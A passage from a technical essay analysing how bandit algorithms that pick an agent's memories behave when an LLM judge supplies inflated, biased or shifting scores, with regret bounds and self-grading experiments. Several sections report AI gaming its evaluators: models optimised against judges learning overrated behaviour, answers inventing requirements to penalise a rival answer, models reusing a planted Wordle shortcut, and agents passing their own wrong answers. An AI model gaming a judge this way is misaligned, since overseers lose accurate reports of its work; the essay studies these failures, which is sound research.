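A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set also did little to predict the results of optimising against it. Before training, a judge that scored immediately agreed with the larger model slightly more closely than one of the reasoning judges did (0.88 against 0.86 on a standard measure of agreement), but optimising against the two judges led to very different results.

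The training experiments by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues updated model weights many times, which allows a more thorough search for the judge's mistakes than choosing among a few hundred memories. But stored text is not necessarily safer, because, as Wahi points out, a small change is enough to produce behaviour the judge overrates if that behaviour is already close to what the model normally does.

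### What a limited amount of inflation costs

In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (2019), Feng, Parkes and Xu analysed bandit algorithms whose arms can alter their own rewards. Their motivating example is a website that recommends restaurants and learns from customers' ratings. A restaurant might offer discounts to earn better ratings and more recommendations, but it can afford only a limited number.

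In this model, each arm has a fixed true reward distribution. When the algorithm uses an arm, the arm can raise or lower the reward, and the algorithm sees only the altered value. The change can depend on everything that has happened to the arm so far. The absolute values of these changes can total at most C(a), the manipulation budget of arm a for the whole run. The best arm has a budget of zero. Regret is still calculated from the true rewards.

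For UCB, Feng and colleagues prove that

True regret ≤ Σ [max(3C(a), 81σ² ln T / Δ(a)) + 1 + 3Δ(a)], summed over the worse arms.

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards and is at most 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. With K arms, fixed gaps and a total budget of C, the bound is of order max(C, K ln T). Thompson sampling and ε-greedy have bounds of the same order. Regret therefore stays logarithmic if the total inflation grows no faster than ln T. If it grows faster than ln T but more slowly than T, the algorithm still uses the best arm on nearly every task in the long run.

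The proof extends the usual argument for UCB. B's index now has three parts: the average of its true rewards, its exploration bonus, and its total inflation so far divided by its number of uses. The last two shrink as the algorithm uses B:

- After 3C(B)/Δ uses, inflation adds at most a third of the gap to B's average.
- After 81σ² ln T/Δ² uses, the exploration bonus is also at most a third of the gap.

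Once B has been used the larger of these two numbers of times, it can beat A only if chance has moved one of the averages a long way. As in the UCB1 proof, such deviations add only a few more uses of B over the entire run.

As with UCB1, the constants make the theorem uninformative for 10,000 tasks. Even with no inflation, its limit is about 1,866 lost successes, when at most 1,000 can be lost. The limit falls below the largest possible loss at about 20,000 tasks. At a million tasks, it is about 2,800 lost successes out of a possible 100,000, and it stays the same for any total inflation up to about 930.

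An idealised run gives a better idea of the likely loss. Suppose the judge wrongly passes B's work 20 times near the start and then scores both memories accurately, perhaps because a developer has corrected its instructions. Each wrong pass adds one point, so after n uses of B, its average is inflated by 20/n. This inflation falls to 0.1, the size of the gap, after 200 uses. B therefore gets roughly 200 extra uses, each losing an average of 0.1 successes, for a total loss of about 20 successes.

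The exploration bonus makes the true figure slightly higher, because B needs less inflation to be chosen while its bonus is still large. In an idealised run of UCB1, B gets about 1,130 uses instead of 880, and the agent loses 25 more successes. By the same arithmetic, this extra loss stays below 40 successes however long the run continues.

The extra regret hardly depends on the gap, because a smaller gap gives B more extra uses but each one adds less regret. The budget term in the bound is therefore 3C(a), which does not include the gap.

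This cancellation works only if the judge is otherwise accurate. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.31 for both memories, the gap between their scores shrinks to 0.059. Inflation of 20 points then leads to roughly 20/0.059, or 340, extra uses. Each still lowers true utility by 0.1, so the loss is about 34 successes.

Feng and colleagues also show that UCB cannot do much better than their bound. An arm attracts the most uses if it spends its whole budget the first time the algorithm tries it. If every worse arm does this and all have the same gap, regret is at least C/2 minus a term of order ln T/Δ. A pass-or-fail score cannot rise by 20 points at once, but an arm can receive a pass at every use until its budget runs out. This lowers the bound only by a further term of order ln T. Spending the budget early also gives a matching lower bound for Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

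In their simulations, with three arms and 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in proportion to the total budget for all three algorithms. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret.

### Whether the theorem applies to memories

The upper bound does not require the arms to have aims, so it can apply to memories as well as to restaurants that want more customers. It holds for any rule that sets the size of each alteration from what has happened so far, as long as the total stays within the budget. The alterations could be a constant amount at every use, random errors, or the result of a fault in the judge that a developer repairs halfway through. Feng and colleagues note that the bound also holds if one adversary controls all the alterations, provided the best arm is protected.

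The lower bound describes arms that raise their scores as early as possible. A memory that received its undeserved passes later, or had some of them offset by undeserved failures, might do less damage than the lower bound suggests. The guarantee still holds if a memory does not act strategically, so treating it as a strategic player is a cautious assumption.

Two other assumptions are harder to defend for an LLM judge. One is that the judge never marks down the best memory, and the other is that total score inflation is limited.

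### When the judge marks down the best memory

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker who can lower the rewards of the better arms can make UCB choose a worse arm almost every time, with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Suppose the judge failed everything done with A and scored B accurately. In an idealised run of 10,000 tasks, UCB1 would use A only about 62 times. The judge would withhold about 37 deserved passes, and the agent would lose about 994 successes. If the judge instead gave B 37 undeserved passes, the agent would lose only about 44 more successes than with an accurate judge.

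Underrating a memory does much more harm than overrating it, because the algorithm stops using an underrated memory and so rarely collects the results that would correct the mistake. It uses an overrated memory more often, and the new results bring the average back towards the truth.

Raising the best arm's score does not weaken the guarantee. If the judge overrates A as well as B, A's inflated score only makes the agent use A more often, which is what the agent should do.

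LLM judges sometimes mark down good work. In one case Wahi describes, a judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. In another, a data-processing error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The reviewing model kept losing marks for correctly flagging them, until the optimiser deleted the tax rules that led it to do so from the instructions. A memory bank with the same faulty labels could delete its best memory in the same way.

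An agent can also influence a judge that compares answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a judge that chose the better of two answers, some of the model's outputs listed requirements that the user had never set. The judge could then penalise the competing answer for failing to meet them.

### Inflation at every use

A restaurant's budget limits its discounts, but no such limit applies to reusing a misleading memory. If a memory's text makes wrong answers look right to the judge once, it will probably do so again, so the total inflation of its score grows with the number of times it is used.

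The result depends on whether the judge ranks A above B. A judge with fixed errors does so only if it inflates B's score over A's by less than the true gap between them. The table compares four idealised runs of UCB1 in which the judge scores A accurately.

| Inflation of B | Total after 10,000 tasks | Lost successes | Total after 1,000,000 tasks | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88 | 0 | 249 |
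| 20 points, once | 20 | 113 | 20 | 286 |
| 0.05 at every use | 96 | 193 | 452 | 904 |
| 0.2 at every use | 1,825 | 912 | 199,500 | 99,750 |

Inflating the score by 0.05 at every use satisfies the condition, so total inflation and true regret both grow logarithmically. An inflation of 0.2 violates it, and B gets nearly every task.

Feng and colleagues' bound still holds in the last case, but it is useless because the total inflation is proportional to T. Algorithms designed to resist corrupted rewards have the same limitation, since their guarantees also weaken as the total grows. Jun and colleagues point out that raising a worse arm's score is an inefficient attack because the total alteration it requires is proportional to T. That would deter an attacker for whom each alteration took effort, but a memory's text inflates its score without any added effort.

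Most of the experimental evidence suggests that inflation repeats. In Wahi's example, the wording that the judge favoured appeared in every explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested repetition more directly, although without an LLM judge. It planted a shortcut to the solution in the word game Wordle and let each model keep its memory over ten games. Three of the five models found the shortcut, often only after several games. After using it once, they almost always used it again.

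Inflation is more likely to happen only once when it comes from an event than when it comes from the memory's text. A single undeserved pass when the agent first stores a memory adds one point, and by the same arithmetic UCB1 loses one or two successes. A fault in the judge also has a limited effect if a developer finds and fixes it. If B's inflation were 0.2 at every use but the developer corrected the judge after 100 uses, the total would again be 20 points.

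Correcting a judge can be difficult. Wahi tried to make an LLM judge's ratings of 54 code repositories agree better with reference scores. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, including more precise definitions and rules for known defects, did not raise exact agreement above the initial 46%. Requiring the judge to write an explanation before giving a score then raised agreement from 43% to 52%. Most of the reference scores came from a model tuned to match human ratings, so these figures partly measure agreement between models.

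A bank that gains memories at a steady rate already lacks a useful regret bound, and limiting the inflation of each memory's score does not limit the total inflation. Suppose the agent stores a new memory every ten tasks, and the judge wrongly passes each one five times before scoring it accurately. Total inflation reaches 5,000 points after 10,000 tasks and keeps growing in proportion to T, although no memory has gained more than five points. This could happen if the agent has learned what text the judge scores highly and writes it into each new memory, and a developer removes that text each time without fixing the cause.

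## What happens when a memory's score changes with use

The logarithmic bounds assume that each memory's mean reward stays fixed for the whole run. Scores can change for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a new judge model or a change in the tasks users send. They can also change because of the agent's own choices, for example if a judge gives higher scores to a kind of work as the agent produces more of it.

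Score changes that the agent doesn't cause do little harm if the developer knows when they happen, because the agent can discard its old scores and start again. If they come without warning, the best possible regret guarantee grows at least as fast as √T, so no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret. When the agent's own choices change the scores, UCB can lose successes in proportion to T even though no memory's true utility changes. Using the remaining memories equally often can restore a logarithmic bound, but the proof requires that use affects every memory's score in the same way.

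### Replacing the judge

Suppose the judge scores memory A at 0.664 and memory B at 0.720, as in the earlier example where it is too lenient towards B. After 5,000 tasks, the developer replaces this judge with an accurate one. In an idealised run, UCB1 has used B about 3,860 times by then, and its average for B still includes the inflated scores. UCB1 therefore uses B on about 2,400 of the remaining 5,000 tasks and loses about 240 successes. An agent that deleted its scores when the judge changed would use B about 645 times and lose about 65 successes.

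If the agent resets at each replacement, the logarithmic bound applies to each stretch between replacements. With S replacements at known times, the total regret is at most S + 1 times the bound for a single run, so it stays logarithmic if S is fixed. Resetting is harder when nobody announces the change. The provider of a rented model may update it without notice, and users rarely warn an agent that their requests are about to change.

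### Why a low-regret algorithm misses changes

When the best memory can change during a run, researchers usually measure regret against an agent that always uses whichever memory is best at the time. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a lower bound for rewards that stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown times. If an algorithm has expected regret R on a problem without changes, there is a version of that problem with two changes on which its expected regret is at least

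C × T / R,

where C depends on the success rates but not on T. The theorem requires the algorithm to use the worse arm at least a few dozen times or so, but not on most tasks. If R grows like ln T, regret on the changed problem grows at least like T/ln T. At least one of the two regrets must be √(C × T) or more, so no algorithm can promise logarithmic regret if such changes are possible.

An algorithm with logarithmic regret rarely uses the worse memory, B. Under Lai and Robbins's asymptotic formula, it uses B about 49 × ln t times in the first t tasks. Its uses of B are about 200 tasks apart by task 10,000 and about 20,000 tasks apart by task 1,000,000.

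Over a million tasks, the formula gives 677 uses of B. If we divide the run into 100 periods of 10,000 tasks, the expected number of uses of B is seven or fewer in at least one period. If B's true success rate rises to 70% for only that period, the agent should switch to B immediately, but seven results cannot reliably distinguish 70% from 50%. On average, the algorithm loses more than 450 successes in that period, compared with about 68 over the whole million tasks when nothing changes.

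The success rates in this argument can stay at 50%, 60% and 70% however long the run is, so when changes are possible, worst-case regret is of order √T even with large, fixed gaps between the arms. In the ordinary bandit problem, worst-case regret is also of order √T, but only because the gap shrinks as T grows.

### The cost of forgetting

Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions of UCB that give old results less influence. Sliding-window UCB computes its averages and bonuses from the last τ tasks only. Discounted UCB keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a number slightly below one after each task. In both versions, past results for an unused memory count for less over time, so its exploration bonus rises until the algorithm tries it again.

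MemRL also gives recent rewards more weight, but it has no exploration bonus, so reducing the weight of old rewards never leads the agent to check whether an unused memory has improved.

If the developer knows roughly how many changes to expect, sliding-window UCB has regret of order √(number of changes × T ln T), which is close to the lower bound. Discounted UCB does almost as well. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* notes that most methods for changing rewards have regret of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

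Garivier and Moulines tested the algorithms on three arms over 10,000 rounds. Two arms had fixed success rates of 50% and 30%. The third succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when its rate rose to 90%. UCB responded to the rise quickly, because its estimate for this rarely used arm was still uncertain. After the rate fell back to 40%, UCB took a very long time to return to the 50% arm. By then it had about 2,000 results from the 90% period, and without exploration bonuses it would need about 8,000 more uses to bring the arm's average down to 50%. Both forgetting versions adapted much faster.

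Forgetting old results increases losses when nothing changes. For two changes in 10,000 tasks, the recommended window is about 430 tasks. Even if every average in the window were exact, sliding-window UCB would use B on about 19% of tasks and lose about 190 successes over the run. The same algorithm without a window would lose about 31 successes. With a fixed window, the loss continues at the same rate for as long as the agent runs, because the algorithm keeps discarding evidence that A is better.

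### Many small changes

Some changes are gradual, such as a slow shift in what users ask for. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the total amount of change instead of the number of jumps. The largest change in any arm's mean reward at each step, summed over the run, must not exceed a variation budget V. For example, if B rises from 50% to 70% and later falls back, that adds 0.4 to the sum.

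They prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

and they give an algorithm that matches this rate up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms K. The rate is worse than √T because the budget allows many changes that are each too small to detect in time.

The proof divides the run into batches of b tasks. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm has a mean reward of 0.5 + ε and the others have 0.5. If ε is about 1/√b, the algorithm can't reliably find the better arm before the batch ends, so it loses about ε per task throughout the run. Shorter batches allow a larger ε but use up the budget V faster. For a small number of arms, the budget runs out when b is about (T/V)^(2/3), which makes the total loss about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With V = 1 and T = 10,000, a batch has about 460 tasks and the better arm's mean reward is about 0.05 higher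 than the others'.

| Rewards | Growth of the best guarantee | Increase from 10,000 to 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with fixed gaps | ln T | 1.5 times |
| A fixed number of jumps | about √T | 10 times |
| A fixed variation budget | T^(2/3) | 22 times |
| A variation budget proportional to T | T | 100 times |

The last row describes a judge or a stream of tasks that keeps changing at a steady rate. Besbes and colleagues explain that an algorithm must then balance the noise in estimates based on few past results against the risk that estimates based on many are out of date.

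If the rewards are judge scores, these rates apply to judge regret. True regret stays low only if the memory the judge currently scores highest is also the best one.

### Scores that rise with use

A judge's scores can also change in response to the agent's choices. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies a version of this problem called affinity bandits. The motivating example is hiring. Interviewers tend to favour candidates who resemble them, and the people a company hires today will interview later candidates. The more people the company hires from one group, the better later candidates from that group will look, even though their ability is the same.

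Something similar could happen with an LLM judge whose prompt includes examples of answers it recently passed. If most of those answers were written with memory B, the judge might start to treat their style as the standard.

In the model, each arm has a fixed true mean reward, which the algorithm never observes. For memories, the expected score would be

s(a) = u(a) × f(share of a),

where the share is the fraction of all past uses that went to memory a. The function f never decreases, so a memory's score rises or stays level as its share grows. Each memory also starts with some imaginary past uses, which represent the judge's initial preferences. Every use of one memory reduces the share of all the others, so their scores tend to fall even though the agent has not touched them. Regret counts true rewards only.

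In the simplest case, f(share) = share. If A and B have each had half the uses, their scores are 0.30 and 0.25, which is the right order. But B scores higher than A once it has had more than 6/11 (about 55%) of the uses. With 80% of the uses, B scores 0.40 and A scores 0.12.

A weaker effect may be harmless. A's true success rate is 1.2 times B's, so B can overtake A only if f is more than 1.2 times as large for a memory that is used nearly every time as for one that is almost never used.

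### Why UCB gets stuck

If B has a lucky start, UCB uses it more often. This raises B's scores and lowers A's, so UCB uses B even more. In a stationary problem, further uses of B would correct the mistake. Here, UCB still tries A occasionally, but the low scores from those trials seem to confirm that A is worse.

Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can have linear regret with two arms whose true means are 0.9 and 0.8. After about 16,200 rounds, its regret is at least 0.098 per round, almost as much as always using the worse arm. The theorem assumes an extreme starting bias of 10 imaginary uses for the better arm and about two million for the worse one. They also explain that linear regret follows from any fixed starting bias in this example, even one that favours the better arm. Early luck can always give the worse arm a large enough lead, and the chance of this does not shrink as the run gets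 longer. The proof doesn't show how large that chance is for a modest starting bias.

Their simulation shows that it need not be tiny. It used two arms with true success rates of 40% and 60%, f(share) = share, and 20,000 rounds. The better arm started with 10 imaginary uses, and the worse arm started with between 1 and 200. By the formula above, the worse arm initially looks better if it starts with more than 15. Faw and colleagues ran each setting at least 50 times and recorded how often the worse arm received more than half of all uses. When the initial bias strongly favoured the worse arm, this happened in most runs of UCB and of two versions of EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary chooses. It also happened in some runs where the initial bias favoured the better arm.

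The problem is hard even when f is known exactly. The algorithm could divide each score by f(share) to recover the true mean, but the result is very noisy for rarely used memories. If A has had 1% of the uses, it passes about once in 167 attempts, and the correction counts each pass as 100. The corrected scores average 0.6, which is right, but estimating that average takes a very large number of uses. In a simulation over 200,000 rounds, UCB with corrected scores had much higher regret than UCB with the true rewards, and its regret growth looked more like √T than ln T.

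### Using the surviving memories equally

Faw and colleagues restore logarithmic regret with an elimination algorithm. It works in rounds, each of which covers many tasks:

1. The agent uses every surviving memory the same number of times, taking them in turn.
2. It averages the scores from this round only.
3. It eliminates any memory whose average is more than a set threshold below the highest average.
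4. It halves the threshold and starts a longer round. The threshold is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the next and so on.

Taking turns keeps the shares almost equal. To see why this matters, write W(a) for the amount by which the judge multiplies the true utility of memory a. The expected difference in score between A and B is

Δ × W(A) + u(B) × [W(A) − W(B)].

The first term is the true gap, reduced or enlarged by the judge. The term in square brackets is the bias that can reverse the order. If the same function f applies to both memories and their shares are nearly equal, W(A) and W(B) are nearly equal too, so this bias almost disappears. Faw and colleagues prove that it becomes small compared with the elimination threshold, provided that the run is long enough. Their bound is at most of order

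f(1/15K)⁻² × Σ ln T / Δ(a), summed over the worse arms.

For a fixed number of memories and fixed gaps, this is logarithmic in T. The algorithm doesn't need to know f or the initial biases, but it must know T in advance. T must also be large, and the initial biases must be small, at most of order ln(K × T) imaginary uses for any memory. With two memories and 10,000 tasks, ln(K × T) is about 10. If an agent runs until somebody switches it off, T isn't known in advance. The usual solution, restarting the algorithm with a longer planned run each time, doesn't work here because the judge's bias carries over from one run to the next. Faw and colleagues don't know whether any algorithm can have sublinear regret without knowing T.

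Using all memories equally also adds a lot of regret when the memory bank is large. With f(share) = share and 100 memories, each gets about 1% of the uses, so a true gap of 0.1 becomes a score gap of 0.001. No consistent algorithm can avoid most of this added regret. Faw and colleagues prove a regret lower bound that, for this f and K memories, is larger than the usual one by a factor of about (K/ln K)², even if the algorithm knows f exactly.

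The theorem's constants are so large that the guarantee is useful only for runs much longer than most real ones. For two memories and 10,000 tasks, the theorem's schedule requires about 1,400 uses of each memory in the first round and 6,200 in the next, so the run ends before the second elimination step. With f(share) = share, the score gap between A and B is 0.05, and the algorithm would eliminate B only when the threshold reached 1/32. In a run of two million tasks, this would happen after about 1.7 million tasks and about 84,000 lost successes. The theorem allows for noisier rewards than pass-or-fail verdicts, so shorter rounds should be enough in practice.

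Eliminating memories is not enough unless the algorithm also uses the remaining ones equally. Faw and colleagues also tested two other algorithms, LUCB and Efficient-UCBV, which use optimistic estimates to decide what to try next. Both appeared to have linear regret in a simple problem that the round-by-round algorithm solved.

### When the judge treats memories differently

The elimination proof assumes that one function f applies to every memory. An LLM judge can break this assumption even if its error rates are the same for all memories. For example, the earlier judge with a leniency of 0.31 for both memories multiplies A's true utility by 1.11 and B's by 1.21.

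This difference is too small to reverse the order, so elimination would still keep A. But if the leniency for B's work is 0.54, B's multiplier rises to 1.44. The bias term is then 0.5 × (1.11 − 1.44), or about −0.17, which outweighs the first term of 0.11. Equal use does not remove this bias, because it comes from the kind of mistakes B leads to, not from how often the agent has used B. Elimination would eventually drop A permanently, and true regret would grow by 0.1 on every later task. UCB1 would also favour B, but it would keep trying A and could recover if the developer later corrected the judge.

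Elimination therefore still requires the ranking condition to hold, but only when the agent uses the surviving memories equally. UCB requires the judge to rank A first at whatever unequal shares of use UCB's choices produce.

### When the judge sees a memory's record

In another kind of feedback loop, each score depends on the memory's past scores. In *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, Tang and Ho (2019) study platforms where users see earlier ratings before giving their own. The equivalent for an agent would be a judge whose prompt mentions how often work that used the memory has passed.

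Whether an algorithm can still learn depends on how this influence grows. Suppose first that the chance of a pass is always

w × (true success rate) + (1 − w) × (pass rate so far).

If w is above zero, the pass rate still settles at the true success rate, but more slowly. Tang and Ho give a version of UCB for such cases, but using it requires knowing how the record influences the scores. For this formula, its regret bound is logarithmic if w is at least one half and grows like (ln T)² if w is one quarter.

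Now suppose that a longer record has more influence. The judge gives its own impression the weight of m past verdicts, so the chance of a pass after n uses is

(m × true success rate + n × pass rate so far) / (m + n).

The judge's own impression gradually stops mattering, and the early verdicts have a permanent effect. With m = 10, A's pass rate settles at a random value with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. B's settles at a random value with a mean of about 50% and a similar spread. Even if the agent used both memories forever, B would end up with the higher pass rate about 32% of the time. Tang and Ho prove that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret here, because the scores contain only a limited total amount of information about the true success rates.

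Hiding the record solves the problem. In their example, Tang and Ho obtain sublinear regret by hiding past ratings during an initial learning phase and then committing to the arm the algorithm used most. With an LLM judge, the developer can leave the record out of the prompt on every task.

### Comparing with the right history

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi warned that regret becomes ambiguous when past choices affect present scores. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret measures how much the agent would have gained by choosing differently on each task if everything before that task had stayed the same.

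An agent can become stuck on B in the example where f(share) = share. B's share is then close to 100%, so it scores about 0.5 on each task. A single use of A would score almost nothing, because A's share is close to zero. Ordinary judge regret is therefore about zero, even though an agent that had used A from the start would score about 0.6 on every task.

Arora and colleagues define policy regret to make this second comparison. In terms of scores, it is

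(total score from using the best single memory throughout) − (the agent's expected total score),

where the first total includes every effect that this different history would have had on the judge. For the stuck agent, policy regret over 10,000 tasks is about 1,000, the same as its true regret.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if past choices can have unlimited effects. A single irreversible choice is enough to show this. Suppose that starting with memory A makes every later score 1, while starting with B makes every later score 0, whatever the agent chooses afterward. The algorithm has no information when it makes the first choice. If it chooses B with probability p, it loses about p × T on average over T tasks compared with always using A. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because both memories would receive the same score on any given task. If the algorithm always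 starts with A, swapping the roles of the memories again makes its policy regret grow linearly with T.

A guarantee is possible if the effects of a choice wear off. Suppose the judge sees only the last m pieces of work. Arora and colleagues divide the tasks into batches longer than m, use one memory for each batch, and give the algorithm only the batch's average score. After the first m tasks of a batch, the judge sees only work done with the current memory, just as it would if the agent had always used that memory. With batches of 100 tasks and m = 5, choices made in earlier batches can distort at most five scores per batch. The method gives policy regret of order (m + 1)T^(2/3) when applied to EXP3 with a suitable batch length.

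This result covers any judge with a limited memory, including one whose standards also change over time. It doesn't cover affinity bandits, because in them a memory's share depends on every past use. Elimination can still achieve logarithmic regret in affinity bandits because each choice has a small, predictable effect, and using the memories equally can balance these effects.

In affinity bandits, past choices change the scores but leave true utility fixed, so true regret keeps its ordinary meaning. If an agent writes its results back into the memory bank, its early choices can also change how often it truly succeeds later. True regret then needs the same correction as judge regret, and the agent should be compared with one that had built a different memory bank from the start.

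## Measured score inflation in agents that grade their own memories

An agent that stores its own results can lower its later success rate if it grades wrong answers as right and then reuses them. Asadolahi and colleagues call this loop the Echo Gap and have made the most direct attempt to measure it. In their tests, three models graded between 31% and 54% of their own wrong answers as right. On a benchmark of database questions, an agent with self-graded memory still did slightly better than one with no memory. Lowering the grades of suspect memories raised its accuracy by a further 2.9 percentage points.

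Related experiments show that memory can reduce success even when rewards are accurate, and that self-judged memory can increase success. No published experiment appears to measure true regret in an agent whose bandit algorithm learns from an LLM judge.

### How often agents pass their own wrong answers

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered factual questions, graded each answer without seeing the correct one, and stored the answer with its grade. Asadolahi and colleagues later compared the grades with the correct answers and repeated the test with two OpenAI models.

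| Model grading its own answers | Leniency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.47 |

The method for determining the correct answers was not the same for every model, so the figures do not rank the models. More capable models have come out since and may be less lenient.

The example of memories A and B used 0.31 and 0.54 as one judge's leniency towards two memories. The figures actually come from two models that each graded its own work, so they don't show that one judge's leniency can differ this much between memories. Asadolahi and colleagues did find that inflation varied by topic, and uneven inflation can reverse a ranking.

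They also define a memory's true worth as whether the stored answer is correct. This differs from its true utility, because a correct answer may not help on the next task and a wrong one may do no harm.

### How an inflated grade affects later answers

In their model, a memory's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent trusts it once retrieved. An inflated grade can raise either factor.

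The retrieval channel operates when the agent picks memories by score. Suppose the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to exp(score/h), where a smaller h means a stronger preference for high scores. Inflating a wrong memory's score by b then makes the agent at most exp(b/h) times as likely to retrieve it. For example, if h = 0.5 and a bank has 80 right memories scored at 1 and 20 wrong ones, the wrong memories account for about 3% of retrievals when they score 0 and about 8% when they score 0.5.

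The trust channel operates even if the agent retrieves memories by similarity alone, because the agent sees each memory's grade in its prompt and relies more on memories marked as correct.

Asadolahi and colleagues say that inflation "compounds" through these channels. But their theorem compares an honest bank with an inflated one at a single moment, so it gives a fixed multiplier and does not show that the harm grows over time.

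A bandit algorithm picks memories by score, so inflated scores would affect which memories it retrieves. It would also keep updating each score, whereas these agents grade a memory only once, when they store it. An undeserved passing grade at the start would therefore matter little unless the later scores were inflated too.

### Why a second opinion did little to correct the grades

One remedy is to have another model regrade the memories. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 memories written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had passed 144 of them, but only 15 of those were right. The reported correlations imply that about one of the other 156 was also right, so Haiku had answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. They also imply a leniency of about 0.45 rather than 0.31, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of memories.

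Each new grader could lower a stored grade but not raise it. Before any correction, the correlation between grades and truth was 0.22.

| Verifier | Correlation of its scores with truth | Correlation of its errors with the original errors | Correlation of corrected grades with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
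| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker using retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The stronger OpenAI judges made many of the same mistakes as Claude. Averaging the judges didn't help much, because the errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best combination of the judges, which Asadolahi and colleagues found using the true answers, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

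The checker that looked up external evidence did far better. It lowered 123 of the 144 passing grades, but none of the 15 given to correct answers. Lowering 123 grades at random lowered about 13 of those 15.

Asadolahi and colleagues draw what they call the error-independence assumption from these results. Under this assumption, a useful verifier must track the truth, and its errors must be nearly uncorrelated with those in the original grades. They say they prove that this is necessary for correcting inflation, but their formula supports a weaker conclusion.

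Suppose the correction moves every grade a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's score. Let β be the amount by which the verifier's error rises, on average, when the original inflation rises by one. The rest of the verifier's error is noise. The variance of inflation across memories after the correction is then

(1 − α(1 − β))² × Var(inflation) + α² × Var(noise).

Variance is a sensible target because inflation that all memories share does not change their order. If β is 1 or more, no correction reduces the variance, but for any β below 1, a small enough correction does. If the verifier's errors vary as much as the original inflation, moving each grade halfway to the verifier's removes about a third of the variance when β = 0.31 and just under half when β = 0.05.

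The experiment fits this weaker reading. GPT-5.4 failed the condition, yet its corrections raised the correlation between grades and truth from 0.22 to 0.32. The repeated answers had almost uncorrelated errors but raised the correlation only to 0.28, because they carried little information about the truth. Only the checker with retrieved evidence met both parts of the condition, but it was also by far the most accurate, so the results can't separate the value of independent errors from the value of accuracy. They do show that, on questions the first model mostly got wrong, new evidence helped much more than another model's opinion.

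### How wrong memories can produce more wrong memories

Asadolahi and colleagues also model the loop in which an agent learns from its memories and writes new ones. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, where "trusted" means that the agent graded them as correct. The model has three steps:

1. The agent's error rate on a new task is e = e₀ + κp. Here e₀ is the error rate when no trusted memory is wrong, and κ measures how much wrong memories add to it.
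2. The agent grades the new result. It passes wrong work with probability L, its leniency, and right work with probability S, its sensitivity.
3. The results that pass join the trusted memories. The share of these newcomers that are wrong is eL / (eL + (1 − e)S).

The bank settles when newcomers are wrong as often as the memories already there. Setting the expression in step 3 equal to p gives

κ(L − S)p² + [e₀(L − S) + S − κL]p − e₀L = 0.

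The database agent described below had e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, L = 0.76 and S = 0.90. With these values the equation becomes

−0.0532p² + 0.5664p − 0.2432 = 0,

and its solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.448. The model therefore predicts that about 45% of trusted memories will be wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues observed 42%. Setting κ to zero, which removes the feedback, gives only 28%.

Near the solution, a small disturbance shrinks to about 38% of its size with each round, so the model does not predict a runaway collapse. With the other values unchanged, every trusted memory would end up wrong only if κ reached 0.68, the value at which an agent with only wrong memories would fail every task.

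The close match between 45% and 42% is weaker evidence for feedback than it seems. The agent with self-graded memory got 46% of the questions wrong, and step 3 alone gives 42% from that error rate and the measured leniency and sensitivity, whatever caused the errors. A better test of the feedback model is its predicted error rate of 49%, which can be compared with the measured 46%.

The 28% figure is lower than an agent without memory would produce, because it is based on a 32% error rate, the rate on tasks where the agent happened to retrieve no wrong trusted memories. The agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With the same grader, about 43% of its passing answers would have been wrong, so a lenient grader and difficult questions could account for nearly all of the observed corruption.

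The estimate of κ may also be too high, because similar questions tend to be similarly hard. An agent that retrieves wrong answers may be facing a question it would have got wrong without them. Asadolahi and colleagues checked this by splitting the questions into three difficulty levels, and κ stayed between 0.32 and 0.40. Difficulty can still vary a lot within a level, so a better check would be to compare the no-memory agent's error rate on the same questions.

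If κ is entirely causal, the loss grows linearly with T. Asadolahi and colleagues report that the share of wrong trusted memories rose and then settled near 42%. The agent would then lose about 0.38 × 0.42 = 0.16 successes per task compared with one whose trusted memories were all correct, or about 1,600 over 10,000 tasks.

### What correcting the grades gained on BIRD

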